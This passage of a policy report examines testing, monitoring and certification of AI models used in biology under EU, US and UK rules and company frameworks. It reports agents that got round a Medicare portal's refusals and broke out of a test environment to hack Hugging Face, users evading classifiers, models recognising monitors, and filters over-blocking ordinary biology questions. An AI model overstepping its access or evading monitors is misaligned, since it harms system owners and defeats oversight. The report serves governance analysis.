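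The group with AI made more partial progress. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, although this difference could be due to chance. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

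The participants' records suggest why the models didn't help more. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner may not recognise these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like.

These results describe the models of mid-2025. The trial ended on August 22, 2025, only about two weeks after participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5. Hong and colleagues published the results on February 18, 2026, by which time newer models had overtaken GPT-5. They warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst risk from advanced models, since users will become more skilled and developers will build easier tools. The funders, who included an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, commented on the design but, according to Hong and colleagues, had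 no authority over it.

By contrast, the more recent *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (Atlantic Council, July 2026) reports that controlled trials have found significantly stronger results among people with modest scientific backgrounds. That doesn't necessarily contradict Hong and colleagues, who note that most earlier published studies measured planning or finding information. Someone may write a much better plan with a model's help and still kill the cells when carrying it out. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models, so the size of their effect on laboratory work is unknown.

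A trial like this is also too slow to support frequent renewals. This one took two months in the laboratory and almost six more to reach publication, whereas a certificate in Srivastava's strictest tier lasts 90 days. A certifier could instead run one large trial a year and rely on computer tests in between. The yearly trial would show how well the computer tests had predicted what people could do in a laboratory.

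Computer tests of biological ability are most useful when a model does badly. A model that fails basic virology is unlikely to help a virologist build a weapon, but a passing score doesn't show whether a model could. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), evaluations of its 2025 models clearly showed that they could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research. The company says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models.

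### What monitors can see

Monitoring has one clear advantage over testing because it observes real use, but it is unclear how well anyone can do it. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on monitoring in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues sorted the workshop comments and extracts from the papers into six types of monitoring. The last column of this table applies them to an imaginary protein laboratory.

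| Type | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | How often finished proteins behave as predicted |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Lost connections between the model and the robots |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Whether staff still question doubtful designs |
| Security | Where attack or misuse is possible | Attempts to order proteins under a false identity |
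| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Orders that lack a required approval |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Whether faster design leads to better medicines |

The experts described problems with all six. They had no trusted standards for what to measure or how, and no agreed way to decide how large a drop in performance should trigger action. Developers often don't know how customers use their models, and customers can't see how the models work. Companies have little incentive to report incidents, and there is no central body to receive the reports. Human reviewers struggle to keep up with the volume, and detailed records may expose private information.

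Often there is also no right answer to compare the output with, or the answer is only known later. This limits how quickly even the best software can detect an error. A blood test can check a dosing model's prediction within hours, but it may take months of animal studies to show that a compound is toxic when a toxicity model predicted it to be safe. A certifier could therefore allow heavier use of the dosing model than of the toxicity model, even if both had passed equally demanding tests.

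Evaluation awareness can also undermine monitoring, since a model that recognises a test might also recognise a monitor. The main security barrier Rao and colleagues found was the difficulty of detecting deception. Consequences are harder to hide, though. If an agent gives a misleading account of its plan, a laboratory can still check its stock for missing chemicals.

Rao and colleagues collected opinions and published examples. They didn't measure how much harm any monitoring system prevents. The workshops took place a year before the best-known incidents involving AI agents.

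### Eighty-four days

The delay is known for one of those incidents. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, during an internal OpenAI test that required it to research public spending on medicines. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal repeatedly refused the agent access and the agent found a way round.

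OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian government on September 10 by emailing a public mailbox that staff checked once a day. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the agency took five more days to inform Australia's cyber security centre.

The known harm was limited. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The agency says the agent also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators are still checking. But the government's systems also failed to detect the breach, so neither OpenAI nor the government knew about it for weeks.

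Of the 84 days, discovery took at least 44 and notification took between 10 and 40 more. OpenAI attributed the notification delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A certificate could shorten notification now just by requiring a deadline and a telephone number, while faster discovery may require better monitoring.

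The breach also came from an internal model during a test, so a certificate that took effect at release would not have covered it, however strict its terms. A developer's tests need monitoring as well if they give an agent access to the internet or laboratory equipment.

Discovery was faster in another case, but still came too late to help. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a technology company. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites anonymous people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI didn't notice for a week. By then others had contained the attack and alerted the FBI. If the sources are right, the victim's defences worked, but OpenAI's monitoring failed to catch the attack in time.

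Neither incident involved biology. A statistics agency can fix the flaw in its portal and restore its files. But if an agent in an automated laboratory had sent out the wrong material on June 18, that material could have been in use, or in somebody's body, long before September 10.

### Scientists whom Anthropic cut off

Anthropic's September 2026 report is the most detailed public account of how people may have misused a company's models in biology. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts and withheld the names of the institutions and countries. It says it does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

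The safeguards worked unevenly. In one case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would alter a virus in dangerous ways. The block led investigators to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts in May. The operator was back within days and began sending refused requests to another company's model, and the research continued.

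In a second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on a dangerous virus. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models confined this work to its weakest models, which the company estimates gave limited, mostly clerical help.

The classifiers allowed most of the work in the other three cases. Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, but these users were trained scientists whose research could equally have led to medicines. One scientist used a recent model, Opus 5, to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. Anthropic concludes that classifiers can't reliably identify a user's intent in such work, and that it should offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users.

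No test before release could have found these cases, because the concern was about who was asking and where they worked. The cases are good evidence that monitoring can reveal misuse that testing can't, but not that it reveals most misuse, because nobody knows how many cases Anthropic missed. Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's judgements without the names and technical details, which it had good reason to withhold.

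They may also disagree about what the cases mean. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, refers to "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Anthropic's own wording is more cautious. It searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A monitor that treated every project as weapons development would have been wrong about most of them.

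### Warning signs spread across companies

If one company refuses a request and another answers it, the first company's monitoring has protected nobody. In an August report led by Guerra, RAND (2026) argues more broadly that companies, governments and countries have built safeguards that don't work together.

The report proposes nine measures. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and a fourth expands screening of customers and biological materials. Three more aim to deter attackers through early warning, better tracing of attacks to their source and rapid response to outbreaks. The last two cover detection through real-time monitoring of how people use AI models and sharing of warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.

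The case for sharing information is that several harmless-looking signs may be alarming together. Suppose a model developer, a DNA supplier and an equipment seller each notice something unusual about a customer, and each sign appears in 1% of innocent customers. Acting alone, each company would have to investigate one in 100 innocent customers. If the signs were unrelated, only one innocent customer in a million would show all three, and investigators could examine every such case.

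The signs are related, however. A vaccine researcher might well ask about a virus, order some of its DNA and buy the equipment to study it, so the real rate of false alarms would be much higher than one in a million. Pooling the signs would narrow the search, but people would still have to find out who each customer was and what they were doing.

Pooling also worsens the confidentiality problem, because a drug company's questions and purchases together reveal more about its plans than either does alone. RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* describes a workshop, held with NTI, whose participants favoured sharing information in ways that protect privacy. For instance, companies might exchange coded identifiers and reveal the underlying records only when several match. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026)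 lists checking audit logs before making DNA among its priorities, which the log proposed by Berke and colleagues would allow.

RAND expects some of its measures to take years, and several would lose much of their effect if the United States adopted them alone. The measures would also need regular checks. For example, companies that screen DNA orders had to update their software after a 2025 study found gaps in it, according to the online research report *Bioweapons*.

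### Which harms each tool can address

Testing works best for errors that are fairly common and that somebody can check. A fault that spoils one design in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 realistic tests, and a developer who finds it before release spares every user the damage. Testing can also rule out some misuse by showing that a model is too weak to help much. Developers need to show this again for each new model, and they may no longer be able to do so for the strongest ones.

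Monitoring is better than testing for rarer errors, provided that people can see the harm and put it right. If a fault occasionally wastes a batch of enzyme, the laboratory can notice the bad batch, fix the fault and make another, so it would not be worth running 600,000 tests to find the fault in advance. When a certificate relies on monitoring in this way, it should limit how long discovery and notification may take, and how heavily people may use the system in the meantime.

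Neither testing nor monitoring is enough to protect against a rare, irreversible error. The laboratory needs a barrier that works whatever the model does, such as a robot controller that rejects forbidden materials. An assessor can test this barrier thousands of times, and a simple controller can't detect a test and behave differently. The controller also stays the same when the developer replaces the model.

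Which safeguards work against misuse depends on the attacker. RAND expects that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone person with few skills, and a classifier can help with that. A well-funded group or a state programme can work around such barriers, so detection and the risk of getting caught matter more. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already vet some users before giving them access to advanced abilities. Vetting can establish that somebody works at a real institute, but not what the institute will do with the results, so vetted users need monitoring too.

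All of this is easier when a developer runs the model on its own computers. If someone misuses an open-weight model, the first sign that others could detect might be an order for DNA.

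## Who must keep checking under current rules, and who does the checking

As of December 2026, the law places most continuing duties on makers of products that governments already regulate, such as medical devices, and on the few companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models. A university that builds a biological design tool usually belongs to neither group. The European Union has put more requirements for ongoing certification into law than the United States or the United Kingdom, although its rules for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect.

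### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act uses two lists to identify high-risk systems. One covers products that already have EU safety rules, including medical devices. The other covers specific uses, such as recruitment and the safety of the electricity supply. Neither list mentions research in biology or chemistry. Software that sets patients' doses would normally count as a medical device, and a model that helps protect a nuclear plant might count as a "safety component" in the supply of electricity.

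The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, clarified that a system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it only improves efficiency. The rules would therefore probably not cover a model that schedules pump maintenance to save money, unless the operator also relied on it to decide whether an emergency pump was fit to run.

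Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must undergo a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, the provider, meaning the company that supplies the system under its own name, does this assessment itself for every use on the second list except biometrics. For regulated products, the assessment follows existing product law, which often requires a "notified body", an independent organisation that national authorities have approved for the work. The nuclear model would need only its provider's own assessment under the AI Act, though the nuclear regulator could still demand more.

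When a notified body is involved, the provider can generally choose which one, so the worry about certifiers who need their clients' business applies here too. Under the July amendment, the European Commission's AI Office instead arranges any outside assessment needed for a system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office entrusts the work to a notified body, and the provider still pays for it.

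### When a provider has to assess again

A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's preamble, gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example.

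A provider that plans a change in advance can avoid a new assessment, much as a medical device maker in the United States can with a change control plan. Article 43 explicitly allows this for systems that keep learning in use. Makers of locked models have similar freedom under the definition of substantial modification.

Suppose a company sells software that sets doses of a blood thinner for adults. In its first assessment, it describes its plan to retrain the software every six months on data from new adult patients and explains how it will test each version. It can then make those updates without another full assessment. If it wants to offer the software for children, it needs a new assessment because the intended purpose has changed. Replacing the language model that reads doctors' notes for the software is a harder case. The company has to judge whether the replacement affects compliance,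 and it will save money if it decides that the replacement doesn't.

Many scientific products will contain a model from another company, and their makers may not have the evidence to assess it. The July amendment helps with this. If a company substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system, or puts an ordinary one to a high-risk use, it becomes the provider. The original provider must then supply documents, explain known limitations and give access for testing, and can be fined if it refuses. But it owes no such help if it has clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, so a company should read the terms before it builds on another company's system.

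### Certificates that expire, for those who have one

Under Article 44, a notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for regulated products and four years for the listed uses. Each renewal requires a reassessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a set deadline.

A certificate that must be renewed and can be withdrawn is a form of ongoing certification, but a provider that assesses itself has no such certificate. Biometrics is the only listed use that normally involves a notified body, so the four-year limit on certificates hardly affects the other listed uses. A self-assessed system can stay on sale indefinitely unless it changes substantially or monitoring reveals a problem.

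The July amendment extends the Act's surveillance rules to regulated products, so a notified body will periodically audit how the provider manages quality. An annual audit could reveal, before the certificate expires, that a company has stopped testing its updates.

All providers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them after sale, including those that do their own assessments. They must also report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days of learning about them. Because the deadline runs from discovery, it would not have shortened the weeks in which nobody noticed the Medicare breach.

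The EU has delayed the high-risk duties until December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, which could leave providers only three months to apply it before the first deadline.

The AI Act will apply to a high-risk system supplied before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A private clinic that buys a diagnostic program in July 2028 could keep using it for years without an AI Act assessment, provided its design doesn't change significantly, though medical device law would still apply. The exception suits a sound locked model, but it also gives companies a reason to delay major improvements.

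### The exemption for science

The Act doesn't apply to AI systems or models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". According to Recital 25, this is because the law should respect freedom of science and not undermine research.

The exemption depends on a system's purpose, regardless of how dangerous the system is. A program that sorts job applications is high-risk under the Act, while a genome model that could help someone design a virus is exempt if its makers built it only for research. Freedom of research is a good reason to spare most laboratories the paperwork, but a weaker reason to exempt the few models that could help cause an epidemic, because most of the people at risk would be outside the laboratory.

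Because of the word "sole", the exemption would not cover GPT-5, which OpenAI developed for many purposes, even when scientists use it. It might cover the system that OpenAI and Ginkgo built around GPT-5 to make proteins. If a company put a university's protein model into a commercial medical device, the device would have to meet the ordinary rules.

A separate provision exempts free and open-source systems unless somebody supplies them for a high-risk use or a few other uses the Act restricts. Research and testing before a product goes on sale are also exempt, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is debatable whether a developer's test of an agent with live internet access counts as real-world testing.

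### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU deals with AI-assisted weapons mainly through its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The AI Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules for new models since August 2026 and will be able to enforce them for existing ones from 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

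A developer can follow the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. The Code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. It asks developers to "continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks" throughout a model's life. Developers who follow it must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others.

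According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the Code requires the developer to run lighter evaluations at chosen points during development and a full assessment before release. The developer then monitors the model and carries out another full assessment before updating the report it gives the AI Office. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed to consider updating the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes what the model can do or a new integration increases the risk.

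These commitments combine periodic checks with re-evaluation triggers, but they don't amount to certification. The developer can release the model without anyone's approval, and it does much of the assessment itself. The AI Office can investigate after release and order changes.

Most biological design tools are too specialised to count as general-purpose models, and those made solely for research are exempt anyway. The rules do cover a large language model that can operate such a tool, so only the language model's developer has a legal duty to consider what the two can do together.

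### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers general models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and send it regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. These summaries matter because some of the summer's incidents began in a developer's own tests. SB 53 doesn't require an outside assessor, but developers must disclose how far they used one.

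New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and imposes similar duties on large developers, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315 is stricter about who does the checking, because it requires annual independent audits from 2028. Annual audits are better suited to checking a company's procedures than its models, which change much faster.

Two other California bills deal with who does the checking. SB 813 builds on the independent verification organisations that Fathom promotes. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would let people report auditors' misconduct.

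Large developers can satisfy several of these laws with much the same work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices fit both California's law and the EU's Code. It says risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life, including after deployment, so OpenAI can decide when most reassessments are necessary.

States can also act after harm has occurred. A lawsuit can punish a developer for poor monitoring, but it can't keep a safety certificate current. In November, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, and the case may take years.

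A university biology model normally falls below both the computing and the revenue thresholds in California.

### Federal tests and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

The federal government tests advanced models by agreement with their developers. President Trump's June 2026 order asked developers to give it access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The full 30 days would include about 21 working days, roughly the minimum evaluators often need for a thorough assessment.

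Developers don't have to take part in the reviews. CBS News reports that neither they nor the government has to publish the results or say that a review took place. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", but outsiders can't tell what the reviewers tested or what they would have considered a failure. According to Semafor, the White House doesn't plan to publish the details of its framework. Semafor describes it as a framework for cybersecurity risks, so it may not cover biology.

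A columnist there defends the secrecy, partly because he thinks there is little to hide. He compares AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which flew long before anyone knew how to make them safe, and he doubts that anyone can certify a model as safe. He thinks the tests are useful because they give the government early knowledge of what is coming. This is a reasonable defence of keeping the test questions secret, since developers could train their models to answer them, but it doesn't explain why the government can't publish which dangers it tests for and what happens to a model that fails.

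The Cato Institute's complaint about unwritten standards was a response to the suspension of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June and then took offline for about 18 days because of US export controls. The government got the model withdrawn quickly, but other developers learned very little about how to avoid a similar suspension.

Anthropic kept changing Fable 5's safeguards after the model returned. The Hindustan Times reports that its filters had blocked many ordinary biology questions, and that an August update cut these mistaken blocks by about 85%. That figure doesn't show whether dangerous questions also got through more often. In September, Anthropic began giving vetted life scientists more access. Both changes probably helped legitimate research, but they also changed who could get which kinds of help, and no federal rule required anyone outside the company to retest the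 model.

### Britain's institute and its new laboratory

The UK also relies on cooperation. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models that developers give it access to. It can publish its findings but can't block a model's release.

In autumn 2026 the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which the Hindustan Times calls the first of its kind. The lab will use AI to speed up research on diseases, medicines and vaccines, and will work to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. Google DeepMind will work with the lab and look to give it access to its Gemini and specialised science models.

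The lab could pay for more laboratory trials of what people can do with a model's help, which certifiers badly need. But up to two-thirds of the money would come from companies whose models the lab might have to criticise. It could protect its credibility by publishing its methods in advance and reporting unfavourable results as fully as favourable ones. The lab may also study university tools, but universities don't have to submit them.

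### What developers promise to check themselves

Companies have promised more than the law requires. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which reached version 3.0 in February 2026, commits the company to publishing recurring Risk Reports, which outsiders can compare over time.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. During research, the company trains and tests the model in isolated environments. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. During external deployment, people outside the company get access. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage.

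OpenAI changes the protections at each stage. Early in training, when it knows least about how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It now thinks the responsible course is to train its most advanced models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of isolation. It also monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. The Medicare breach exposed a gap in the oversight of internal tests, which these measures address.

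OpenAI itself decides whether a model passes. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI can also change the requirements. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds.

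Internal reviews can still delay a release. OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards, even though the delay presumably cost OpenAI sales. But outsiders can't tell how many other models should have been held back.

### Outside evaluators within the company

In September, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same kind of access as its employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Evaluators who work inside a company can examine training records and internal use, which a short test before release would not cover.

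On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. That is about 24 person-months of work, or six times what the outside review of DeepMind's safety case took. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

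In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. The projects are short, and the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages or talk to whomever they like. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired also think the terms would make it easy for the company to hide problems.

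The publication terms give the evaluators some protection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so, and readers would at least know that something was missing.

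The four projects concern how models behave and how well OpenAI supervises them. None is designed to measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so even a favourable report would provide little evidence about that danger.

### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | When checks happen | Binding? | Who checks | Does it reach university biological design tools? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
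| EU high-risk rules | Before sale and after substantial modifications; periodic renewal where there is a certificate; continuous monitoring | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The provider or a notified body | Not if made solely for research |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Throughout a model's life, with full assessments before release and report updates | The Act is binding; the Code is voluntary | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision | Rarely |
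| California SB 53 | Before a new or substantially modified model; yearly framework review; after incidents | Yes | The developer, which reports to the state | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Continuing duties, with reports triggered by incidents | Yes, from January 2027 | The developer, which reports to the state | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly, from 2028 | Yes | Independent auditors | No, it is aimed at large developers |
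| US federal testing | Once, up to 30 days before release | No | The federal government | No, it covers the most advanced models |
| UK institute and laboratory | No fixed schedule | No | Government researchers, with company help | They could study them, but universities need not take part |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Periodic Risk Reports | No, it is the company's own policy | Anthropic, with outside evaluators pledged | No |
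| OpenAI's stage reviews | Triggered by each move to a new stage | No, they are the company's own policy | OpenAI's staff, leaders and board committee | No |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Pilot projects lasting weeks or months | By agreement with OpenAI | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | No |

The gap for university tools is partly deliberate, since most pose little danger and the burden would fall hardest on small research groups. But thresholds based on computing power or revenue also miss the few small models trained on sensitive pathogen data. The data criterion that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed would cover those models and exempt the rest.

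Governments could also put the duty on the companies that turn designs into physical material. The Hindustan Times reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among those who have asked the US government to make DNA suppliers screen every order, verify their customers and keep records. Such a law would apply to designs from any tool, certified or not, but Congress has not yet passed one.
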